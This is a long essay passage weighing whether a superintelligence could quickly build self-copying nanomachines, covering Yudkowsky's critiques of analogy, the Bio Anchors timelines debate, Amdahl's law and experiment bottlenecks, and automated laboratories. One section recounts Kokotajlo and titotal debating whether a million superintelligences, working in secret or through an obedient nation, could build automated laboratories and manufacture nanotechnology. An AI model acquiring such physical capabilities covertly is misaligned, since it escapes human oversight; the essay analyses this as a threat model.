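Yudkowsky now relies on the example of cells, but he has long been a severe critic of arguments from analogy. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that no law of nature requires things that are alike in one way to be alike in another. His main example was artificial neural networks, computer programs loosely modelled on the brain. Some of their builders expected them to be intelligent because, like brains, they were large, parallel and interconnected. Yudkowsky called this "science by voodoo doll" and pointed out that earthworms have neurons too. He wanted designers to explain how a system worked without mentioning what it resembled, just as an engineer can explain how a computer chip adds numbers to someone who has never seen an abacus.

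*Failure By Analogy* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies the same standard to flight. Inventors built machines with flapping wings because birds flap theirs, and the machines didn't fly. The Wright brothers watched birds, but they calculated lift from how air behaves over a wing. Yudkowsky concluded that their aircraft would have flown just as well if birds had never existed.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (Hanson, 2008) that every comparison ignores some details, and that the important thing is to ignore the right ones for the question at hand. In his example, someone deciding whether to carry a hammer in a tool kit needs to know only its volume and mass, while someone who wants to hang it on a wall cares about its texture and colour. For the second purpose, a mask may be a better comparison than another tool.

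This was part of a longer debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how AI would change the world. Hanson compared the arrival of machine minds with earlier changes in economic growth, such as the beginnings of farming and industry. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about how well different processes search for designs. He answered Hanson the next day in *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Hanson commented there that people always have to understand new things with ideas formed from old ones.

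Hanson's hammer explains why cells can be good evidence on one question about nanotechnology and poor evidence on another. An alga is an excellent comparison for whether tiny machines can copy themselves at all. But the time needed to build a first prototype depends on the number of new parts, the tools available for making them and how long each one takes to test. A new kind of chip plant may be a better guide to those than an alga. Yudkowsky's test is useful for checking such a comparison, because anyone who can explain the mechanism no longer has to rely on the resemblance.

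But Yudkowsky's main example turned out badly. Neural networks are now the basis of the leading AI systems, and a later commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* wrote that the passage had "aged poorly". Yudkowsky was right that looking like a brain did not guarantee intelligence, since neural networks also needed better training methods and far more computing power. Even so, people who followed the analogy were working on the right kind of machine. Likewise, showing that cells are weak evidence for nanomachines does not show that nanomachines won't work.

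### Twenty watts

In 2021 Yudkowsky used a similar argument against attempts to predict when human-level AI would arrive. His main target was "Bio Anchors", Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and when someone would be able to afford it. Cotra estimated the amount of computation by averaging several figures based on biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and another counted the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

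*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents the dispute as an imaginary conversation. It begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and AI to match human intelligence then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI still did not match human intelligence.

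Yudkowsky thought Moravec had extrapolated the one quantity that was easy to graph. The date also depended on how much people knew about building minds and how much computing power a mind would need at each level of knowledge, and nobody could graph either of those. Yudkowsky also recalled that in 1999, as a teenager, he had wrongly predicted a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

Yudkowsky's best-known objection compares computation to energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that human-level AI must arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, so the amount a brain performs is no better a guide to when human-level AI will arrive. People notice the mistake with energy only because they know more about how each uses energy than about how each uses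 computation.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021). He had already argued, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (Karnofsky, 2021), that Cotra's method was most useful for setting limits. If a method that needs a lot of computing power would produce transformative AI once that much power was available, someone would probably have produced it by then, using either that method or one that needs less. The estimate was therefore a "soft upper bound" on the date, whether or not anyone built AI in the way Cotra had described.

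As for the 20 watts, Karnofsky said he would take an argument from energy seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it reached roughly insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation came much closer than energy to meeting these conditions.

Yudkowsky objected to the bound because he thought the expensive method might not work at all. He suspected that enlarging the AI systems of the time would soon stop producing much improvement. Karnofsky thought that enlarging something close to those systems could well work.

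In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the dispute, Alexander (2026) finds that Cotra was right to expect steady progress from more computing power, and that the complete change of method Yudkowsky expected has not happened. But Cotra's central date in the 2050s now looks much too late. Her largest error was expecting researchers to make AI training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power, which takes better methods into account, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that is 140,000-fold growth instead of 600-fold.

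This error came from the estimate of how fast people would improve their methods, not from the figures for the brain. That estimate had to come from research on AI, and Cotra based hers mainly on one paper about image recognition. Yudkowsky was therefore right that biology left out something essential to predicting the date, but wrong to treat the biological figures as worthless. A forecast of nanotechnology based on the growth rate of algae also leaves out how fast people will improve their methods.

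### Bounds and estimates

Yudkowsky's own use of cells looks open to the objection he makes about brains and computers. If those work too differently for one to be a guide to the other, the same ought to be true of algae and diamond-like machines.

His best defence is that he uses cells to set a bound rather than make an estimate. In the 2021 essay he drew two such conclusions from brains, neither of which included a date. He thought human-level AI was possible, and would therefore probably come eventually, because brains already have that level of intelligence. He was also sure that a mind could run on less computation than a brain uses, since neurons are slow, noisy and wasteful.

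The lower bound from cells is equally sound. The best replicator that physics allows must perform at least as well as an alga, whatever materials or methods engineers use, because the alga is itself a possible replicator. But the best possible replicator might perform no better than the alga. To show that it would perform much better, Yudkowsky and Soares need their other arguments, about the limits of natural selection and the weakness of protein.

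The bound applies even less to development time. An AI could quickly produce a replicator that performs no better than algae, by growing algae, but algae set no limit on how long it would take to build a better one. Karnofsky's bound on the date of AI did set a limit, but only by assuming that a particular method would work. Yudkowsky rejected that assumption as unproven. By the same standard, the assumption that a superintelligence could soon build stiff replicators needs its own evidence.

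In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that early superhuman AIs might not be able to build Drexler's machines, even if the machines are physically possible. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because they consider the problem mostly one of thinking. Cells therefore support the claim that a superintelligence would have something powerful to build, but the claim that it could build it soon rests on that guess.

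### Four things nature did first

The table compares four past attempts to match nature, which might show how long such work usually takes. Each starting date marks an early step towards understanding how to do the task by machine, and other starting dates would give different intervals.

| What nature did first | Early step | First useful machine | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 1799, George Cayley's fixed-wing design | 1903, the Wright brothers' aircraft | 104 |
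| Capturing sunlight | 1839, Edmond Becquerel's discovery that light can produce a current | 1954, the silicon solar cell | 115 |
| Fusion | 1939, Hans Bethe's account of the Sun's reactions | 1952, the hydrogen bomb; no power station yet | 13, or 87 so far |
| Thinking | 1943, a mathematical model of nerve cells | 2020s, general-purpose AI | About 80 |

Aircraft soon surpassed flying animals in speed and load, but the comparison is closer on energy efficiency. Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in *Flights of wonder* (2020) that "Evolution mostly won." AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines. One measure was the flyer's mass multiplied by the distance it could travel per joule of energy. The wandering albatross scored about 2.2 kilogram-metres per joule, compared with 0.61 for a Boeing 747-400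 and 0.042 for the Wright brothers' first aircraft. Allowing for uncertainty, the albatross was two to eight times as efficient as the best machine.

The albatross gets a great deal of help from the wind, however. In still air, the score is

score = (lift / drag) × efficiency / g,

where efficiency is the share of the flyer's energy that goes into moving it forward, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The lift on an albatross is about 20 times the drag, and muscles turn roughly a fifth of the energy in food into work. A bird flapping through still air would therefore score about 20 × 0.2 / 9.8, or 0.4, a little less than the 747. Much of the bird's advantage comes from its skill at taking energy from moving air. Energy Daily describes a project to give drones the same skill.

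In a 2022 update, AI Impacts added the Zephyr S, a solar-powered aircraft, with a score of 111.7, about 50 times the albatross's. That would reverse the result, but the figure must either be wrong or leave out most of the energy, perhaps because sunlight is free. By the same formula, even with a perfect motor, the aircraft would need about 1,100 times as much lift as drag to reach that score, and the best gliders manage about 70 times.

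An early solar cell, made by Bell Laboratories in 1954, turned about 6% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, whereas most crops store 1 or 2% as plant matter. The comparison is fairer if the machine also has to store the energy as fuel. A modern panel that turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, connected to equipment that stores two-thirds of that energy as hydrogen, stores about 13% overall, which is still well above most crops.

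Fusion was harder because engineers could not copy the Sun's gravity, which holds its fuel together, or its enormous size, which makes up for very slow reactions. Per kilogram, the Sun produces thousands of times less power than a human body. A power station needs much faster reactions, in a fuel several times hotter than the Sun's centre, and another way to contain that fuel. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after delivering 2.05 megajoules to it with lasers, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

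Brains and AI are the least settled case. According to Alexander's 2026 review, tests by the evaluator METR showed that AI systems had progressed from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, and were close to managing tasks that take a day. Brains still learn with much less energy. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, whereas training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took about 1,300. But millions of people can use one trained model, while each human brain has to learn for itself.

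These cases suggest that human researchers take about a century to match nature, but a different selection would give a very different answer. Nuclear fission went from discovery in 1938 to a working reactor in 1942, although nobody knew of a natural reactor until 1972. That year, scientists found the remains of one in a uranium deposit in Gabon, where fission had taken place about two billion years earlier. Fusion power has been slow to develop even though the sun is a natural example. People could therefore use fission or the hydrogen bomb to argue that nanotechnology will arrive quickly, or fusion power to argue that it will be slow.

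### Estimating particular technologies

Epoch AI calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases someone uses to predict a new one, and each side can answer the other's set with its own. This is especially easy to do with growth rates. Someone who expects an AI-run economy to grow quickly can point to fruit flies, and a doubter can point to elephants or car factories.

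Epoch AI's July 2026 essay proposes a different method, in three steps:

1. Choose a particular technology and define it precisely, such as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onward.
2. State the assumptions about the AIs, including their abilities, numbers, speed and equipment.
3. Estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

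This is exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Forecasters could vary the assumptions to see which ones matter, for example by asking how much sooner nanotechnology would arrive if the AIs worked a hundred times as fast as people. The method would break one large dispute into smaller ones that specialists could examine, although forecasters would still need some comparisons to judge how many experiments a new technology requires.

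The first of three objections Epoch AI considers is that people have already done this work. Epoch AI replies that most forecasts concern the whole economy, which can grow a great deal without producing any particular invention. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how humanity might launch self-copying probes towards every galaxy it could reach, but not how AI would change the time required. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of the work it wanted, Binder's design for a fast-growing solar power system.

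The second objection is that the future is too uncertain to predict. Epoch AI points to successful predictions such as Tsiolkovsky's calculations for rockets, which also ruled out gunpowder as too weak a fuel. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and television through satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before anyone did it. *If Anyone Builds It* adds the example of the computer, whose theory Alan Turing and others developed before engineers could build one.

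Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they succeeded, and there are failures too. In 1960 the physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would scoop up hydrogen from space and use it as fuel. The design seemed to need no new physics, but later calculations suggested that drag and energy losses would exceed the thrust.

Exploratory engineers try to avoid errors by choosing designs that are easy to analyse and leaving wide margins. Drexler's 1992 book described computers made of sliding rods because their behaviour was easier to calculate than that of tiny electronics. According to If Anyone Builds It, he and Merkle analysed a more advanced design four years later and found that each operation would give off 10,000 times less heat. His robot arm design called for millions of atoms, while a later sketch of a similar arm called for only 2,596. These results suggest that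 the original designs were far from optimal. Nobody has built any of these machines, so they don't yet count as successes for the method.

The third objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This is a good way to set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. But if the expert-level AIs would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed, and the analysis could at best identify what the superintelligence would have to do better.

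### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about another kind of self-replicator that nobody had made. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and life mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The scientists recommended that nobody make one. They feared that it could spread and cause serious harm, because many natural defences against bacteria depend on the handedness of molecules.

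Specialists took the warning seriously partly because the group that gave it included experts on immunity, ecology, plant disease and synthetic biology, some of whom had previously hoped to create mirror cells. The group also published a technical report of about 300 pages. They examined reasons why such an organism might be harmless, including a possible shortage of food it could use, and found none they could rely on.

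Their analogy also passes Bartha's test much better than the one between algae and stiff replicators. Chemistry works almost identically for a molecule and its mirror image, so the internal machinery of a fully reversed cell should work like that of an ordinary one. The individual mirror-image proteins that chemists have made behave as expected. The critical difference is how the organism would interact with ordinary life, and researchers can study much of that with separate molecules, without making the organism. A stiff replicator would differ from a cell in its materials, its surroundings and how it assembled its parts, and nobody can test all those changes by studying one reversed molecule at a time.

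The scientists estimated how long it would take to make the first mirror bacterium from the state of laboratory methods, not from how fast bacteria multiply. They thought it was at least a decade away and would require major technical advances. They also asked other researchers to look for mistakes in their reasoning, and said that strong evidence of safety could change their recommendation.

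## How much laboratory work thinking can replace

To invent a new kind of machine, a superintelligence would have to think and run experiments, and faster thinking shortens only the thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, and illustrate it with a shopping trip. Someone takes three hours to buy groceries, two of them spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the two hours to twelve minutes, so the whole trip takes an hour and twelve minutes, which is 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make the trip only three times as fast, because the hour in the shop would remain.

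Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to computers with many processors in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Suppose waiting for experiments takes a tenth of a project's time, and an AI does everything else 10,000 times as fast as people do. The speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,000), or 9.99. A project that takes people ten years would take the AI one year of experiments and about eight hours of thought. A still faster mind could save only some of those eight hours. If experiments took half the project's time, the AI would finish only twice as fast as people. If they took a hundredth, it would finish 99 times as fast.

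Yudkowsky and Soares deny the law's assumption that the amount of experimenting stays fixed. If the AI could also do the experiments in a tenth of the time, the ten-year project would take about five weeks.

### Substitutes for experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways in which a fast thinker could spend less time on experiments:

- It could find the answer in old data. Some AI systems already learn to control robots entirely in simulation.
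- It could think of a faster test that is about as reliable.
- It could run many quick, unreliable tests at once and combine the results.
- It could put many questions into one complicated experiment, and do the extra work of untangling the answers.
- It could build something that does the experiments faster. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory one by one, it might order a single microbe that makes them all.
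- It could take its ten best guesses about how the world works and design a device that would succeed whichever was right.

Statisticians know that some of these methods work. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 21 such tests is right 97% of the time, as long as their errors are independent. If exactly one of 1,000 ingredients produces an effect, a chemist can identify it with ten mixtures, all tested at once. The chemist numbers the ingredients in binary and uses each ingredient's digits to decide which mixtures it goes into.

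Both methods can fail in a laboratory. If the same impure chemical spoils all 21 tests, their agreement is not evidence that the result is correct. Ingredients also often interfere with one another when mixed. Running tests in parallel helps least when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. If a prototype needs 50 versions, and each takes a week to make and test and reveals the fault that the next must fix, the work takes 50 weeks no matter how many laboratories are available.

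### Einstein, the genome and space probes

Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with historical examples, starting with Albert Einstein. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, eight years passed before anyone tested general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, on new data. That counts from 1911, when he first calculated how much the Sun should bend starlight. But he completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in May 1919.

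Physicists had good reason to believe general relativity before the 1919 eclipse, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier and Newton's theory could not account for. Here, old data took the place of a new experiment. But Einstein's 1911 figure for the bending of starlight was half the correct one. He found the mistake four years later by thinking it through, and an AI that had acted on the 1911 figure before then would have relied on a wrong value.

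Yudkowsky once made a much stronger claim, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. titotal argued that three frames would not be nearly enough. The dispute hardly matters for nanotechnology, because physicists already know the laws that govern atoms and an AI could look them up, though it would still have to work out what a particular machine would do.

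The Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read all of a person's DNA, is an example of people removing bottlenecks as they went. It finished $300 million under its $3 billion budget and took 13 years instead of the planned 15, which is only 1.15 times as fast. Later progress in reading DNA is much better evidence that bottlenecks can be removed. *Levers for Biological Progress* (McCarty, 2024) puts the cost of reading a human genome at $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021, a fall of about 140,000-fold. But the cost of making DNA fell only about 200-fold in 25 years, and it has not fallen since 2020. Clever people have worked on both, so the difference probably has more to do with chemistry than with how hard they thought.

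When experiments are very expensive, as with space probes, engineers spend years getting the design right and include instruments they can use for experiments nobody has thought of yet. Many probes work the first time, but engineers build them largely from parts they have used before and test them in vacuum chambers and on shaking tables before launch. Even so, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because two teams had used different units of measurement.

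The LessWrong post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* makes a similar point about electronics. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works on the first attempt because other people have already measured how every chip on it behaves. Nobody has measured how the parts of a stiff nanomachine behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the GPS satellites as an example of a design that works whichever theory is right. They describe the satellites as having two clocks, one that allowed for relativity and one that did not. In fact, a test satellite launched in 1977 had one clock, with a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on. The engineers left it off for about 20 days, saw the clock run fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched it on. This worked well because there were only two possibilities.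 A new machine may depend on many uncertain assumptions at once. If it depends on 20, each 95% likely to be right and independent of the others, the chance that all are right is only 36%.

### Calculating instead of testing

An AI could skip many experiments if it could calculate their results from the laws of quantum mechanics, but an exact calculation is feasible only for the smallest systems. Electrons repel one another, so a physicist cannot treat them separately and needs a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. For N electrons on a grid with K points in each direction, that takes K^(3N) numbers. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. Even on a coarse grid of ten points in each direction, describing them takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

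Chemists use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks only the density of electrons in each region of space. Its computing time grows roughly as N³, compared with N⁷ for the method chemists usually treat as the standard of accuracy for small molecules. The table shows the practical effect.

| Cost grows as | Cost of doubling the system | Cost of a system ten times as large | Largest system on a computer 1,000 times as fast |
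|---|---|---|---|
| N³ | 8 times | 1,000 times | 10 times as large |
| N⁴ | 16 times | 10,000 times | 5.6 times as large |
| N⁷ | 128 times | 10 million times | 2.7 times as large |

Small errors in these calculations matter because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on the energy it requires. At room temperature, an error of 0.06 electronvolts changes the predicted speed about tenfold. An error of 0.2 electronvolts, which is common with methods that need less computation, changes it more than 2,000-fold. In CBN's silicon experiments, the energy gap between two bonds was less than 0.2 electronvolts, and the calculations predicted the wrong bond.

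An engineer who runs a molecular nanotechnology company wrote in a forum discussion that even simulations that ran for days or weeks seldom matched what happened in the laboratory. The engineer thought that planning mechanosynthesis accurately would require N⁷ methods, whose computing time grows as the seventh power of the size of the system, and that these could handle nothing larger than helium. But chemists regularly use these methods on molecules with a dozen or more atoms, and versions that ignore the tiny effects of distant electrons on one another can handle hundreds. The seventh power comes from one way of doing the calculation, and a superintelligence might well find a better one.

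Other participants pointed out that people had said much the same about predicting the shapes of proteins, which AI later learned to do well. But that AI learned from a very large collection of measured shapes. There is no such collection for the parts of stiff nanomachines, and an AI that learned from simulations alone would also learn their errors. One participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years, with limited computing power and no useful experiments. That participant gave them a 40% chance of working out how to build nanotechnology, while the engineer's answer was "No, absolutely not."

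A designer can also choose machines that are easy to predict, as exploratory engineers do. Drexler has written that engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. Where they could not calculate the strength of a type of steel, they pulled a sample until it broke. An AI could likewise choose reactions in which the wrong result takes far more energy than the right one, so a rough calculation would be enough. This seems the best reply to the argument that prediction takes too much computing. But the bridge builders still had to test their steel, and the equivalent for nanomachines is making the parts and testing them.

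A more fundamental limit may apply to some materials. According to Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025), no ordinary computer can predict certain quantum systems, whatever program it runs. The clear examples are highly engineered, and the essay leaves open whether any occur in nature. A simple carbon or silicon gear is unlikely to be such a system, since its electrons mostly stay in ordinary bonds.

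### Chaos and rubber gaskets

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so prediction soon fails even if the equations are perfect. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold every time the ball hits one of the table's round bumpers. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of about 240 million (5¹²) and is as large as the bumper. Measuring the starting position 1,000 times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces (ln 1,000 / ln 5 = 4.3).

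*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) concludes that performance on some tasks has a limit that no amount of intelligence can raise. One reply, *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, argues that people also face chaos and still make plans that work, by avoiding chaotic systems or controlling them. For example, a double pendulum swings unpredictably, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

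The reply is right about most machines. Molecules in a liquid move chaotically, but a chemist needs to know only their average behavior, which is often easy to predict. An engineer can design a stiff arm to return to the same position after every knock. Chaos would be a bigger problem for an AI that had to predict how particular people would react to its plans over several months.

Laboratory work also goes wrong in ways that nobody thinks to simulate. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into the samples and interfering with an enzyme. Moriarty's team had similar trouble in the diamond experiments, where it could not keep a good tip on its microscope. A perfect simulation of the intended reaction would not have helped with either problem, because neither came from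 the reaction itself. An AI might have found the leak sooner, but only with sensors that could detect it or a person to look for it.

### Returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine would add to production. In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, a former biologist and the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed asking the same question about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory that is short of something else may gain little from more intelligence. Amodei lists five things that could run short or get in the way: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability of complex systems, what laws and people will allow, and what physics permits. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too little data to choose between them, and a superintelligence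 might do no better until it had built a larger accelerator.

Amodei imagines millions of AIs, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. This tenfold speed-up is about what Amdahl's law gives if a tenth of the work is waiting, although Amodei reaches it by a different argument. He believes that a small number of discoveries, about one a year, drive most progress in biology, and that more talent would have produced many of them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

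He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, though both would be a hundredfold speed-up. The difference is that some experiments have to follow others, and each takes a certain time. Ten years leaves room for many rounds of experiments, with many running at once in each round, while one year leaves room for only a few rounds.

Some readers thought this far too cautious, since nobody knows how much a superintelligence could learn from existing data. McCarty, a founding editor of the biology publisher Asimov Press, thought Amodei had said too little about the tools biologists would need. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in *E. coli*, and even in that much-studied microbe, hundreds of genes have unknown functions.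 When researchers deleted an important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal.

McCarty also suggests ways to speed up the work, such as replacing *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in under ten. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that researchers can attack a bottleneck directly. McCarty estimates that doubling the growth rate would save a day or two per experiment, which gives an idea of how much to expect from one such improvement.

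These are problems with living cells, and a dry machine made of silicon would not have to grow or divide. But anyone who started from biology, as Drexler and Yudkowsky both proposed, would face all of them first.

### Kokotajlo and titotal

In September 2023 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to titotal in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*. He agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce atomically precise manufacturing in the near future, but he asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years.

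Kokotajlo first asked whether such machines are physically possible. He gave an 80% chance that a self-copying, general-purpose factory could be made of diamondoid, and 95% if any material was allowed. titotal's figures were at most 10% and more than 95%. Kokotajlo's second claim was stronger, since he meant something dramatically more impressive than ordinary life, but both thought a better replicator was very likely possible. Their disagreement about diamondoid had little effect on their forecasts, because Kokotajlo thought there was only about a 5% chance that anyone would use diamondoid.

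They also agreed that if the machines are possible, a galaxy full of superintelligences could build them in a million years. Kokotajlo used this thought experiment to divide the problem into three inputs: clever ideas, experiments and computing power. He expected a million superintelligences to have plenty of ideas, but could not decide whether experiments or computing power would run short. Nobody knows to within several powers of ten how much of each the job requires. But a million superintelligences could supply many powers of ten more than people have so far, so he put their chance of success at about 50%.

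titotal guessed that they would fail, because experiments would be the bottleneck. Quantum simulations can take weeks, people have to order parts and prepare samples, and an AI that relied on human laboratories would have to work at their pace. An AI that wanted to do without people would first need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build, and that would probably take more than a few years as well.

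Kokotajlo replied that people in a laboratory need not slow the work down much if they only carried out an AI's instructions. He thought a million superintelligences with an obedient nation to help them could build an automated laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most. titotal had been picturing an AI that worked in secret, doubted that a million of them would cooperate, and thought someone in the obedient nation would probably warn the rest of the world. Kokotajlo admitted that his 50% estimate was a wild guess and said that titotal's numbers were no better.

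Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many laboratories the AI would control. An AI with a government's open support could avoid most of titotal's dilemma by using existing laboratories while it built better ones. An AI in hiding would not have that option, and Kokotajlo accepted that secrecy would make the job significantly harder.

### Mathematics, where nobody has to wait

Since that exchange, AI has made very fast progress in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day they had a version that a computer could check line by line. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

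These results are strong evidence that AI can find ideas that people failed to find for decades, and they make Kokotajlo's assumption about how easily ideas can be found more plausible. Some of this ability should carry over directly to chemistry, because finding a faster way to calculate how electrons behave is largely a mathematical problem. But while a proof needs no further testing once a computer has checked it, a chemist who calculates without error can still be wrong about a sample because it contained something the calculation left out.

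Fast checking also lets an AI practise. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI systems become good at whatever they get to practise. For most physical tasks, he says, the data for practice do not exist yet, so even an AI that learned much more from each example would have nothing to learn from. He doubts that simulations can supply the missing data, because an AI cannot tell whether it is improving at a task unless it can try the real task. For nanomachines he is partly right. An AI could reasonably practise in a simulator that correctly predicted a few hundred real reactions, but someone would have to carry out those reactions first.

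### Choosing better experiments

A smarter experimenter might also need fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight problems in AI research, such as how to choose the data for training a language model. The AI under test only described experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours on one powerful processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best attempt on each problem set the standard.

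The best AI, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37. If the same improvement applied to a project that spends a tenth of its time on experiments, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 10 times to 23 times. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores had improved much more slowly.

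Jaffe and Sherburn also measured more directly how far thinking can replace experiments. They asked AI systems to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models' error was halfway between the error from guessing that each score would equal the previous one and the smallest error that random variation allows. In another test, they made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think for longer while it waited for results. This made it about 1.4 times as efficient and cost 53% more, but the confidence interval included no improvement.

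Chemistry is a much harder setting than *TasteVal*, where an experiment is a computer program, and scoring one typically takes less than ten minutes and gives nearly the same answer each time. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the models became roughly half as efficient, though four problems are too few to be sure. The best human experts checked how much their results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment to check for chance variation. In a laboratory, an AI with that habit could spend months pursuing a result caused by a leaking gasket.

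None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a component that was missing from the published literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, so this does not show that people are more original. The 2.3-fold advantage therefore came from making good use of known methods. Known methods may be enough to improve a catalyst, but stiff nanomachines would probably require new ones.

### Laboratories without hands

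Automated laboratories have produced results with real materials, but on easier problems than nanotechnology. In 2020 a robot at the University of Liverpool carried out 688 experiments in eight days, moving between ordinary laboratory instruments. It was looking for a mixture that uses light to produce hydrogen from water, and found one six times as active as those it started with.

In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, attempted the harder task of making solid compounds that computers had predicted. Its designers reported 41 successes out of 58 targets in 17 continuous days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. In many cases, the software seemed to have mistaken a known compound, with its atoms arranged less regularly, for the new one. The robots mixed and heated the ingredients quickly enough. The weak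 point was identifying what they had made, and a better AI might do that much better.

Early in 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper recipe for making protein outside cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost by 40%. It needed only six rounds because the laboratory tested thousands of mixtures at once. This is the kind of parallel testing that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and it works when the experiments are small, cheap and alike.

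These laboratories weaken titotal's dilemma for work with liquids and powders, since an AI could start with equipment that already exists. They help less with mechanosynthesis. The AI-run microscope at Oak Ridge needed more than a day for one small structure, so testing thousands at once would take thousands of microscopes, each with its own vacuum chamber and carefully prepared surfaces. An AI might design a cheaper instrument that does many operations in parallel, but it would have to build and test that instrument with the slow ones.

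## AI-designed proteins as a test case

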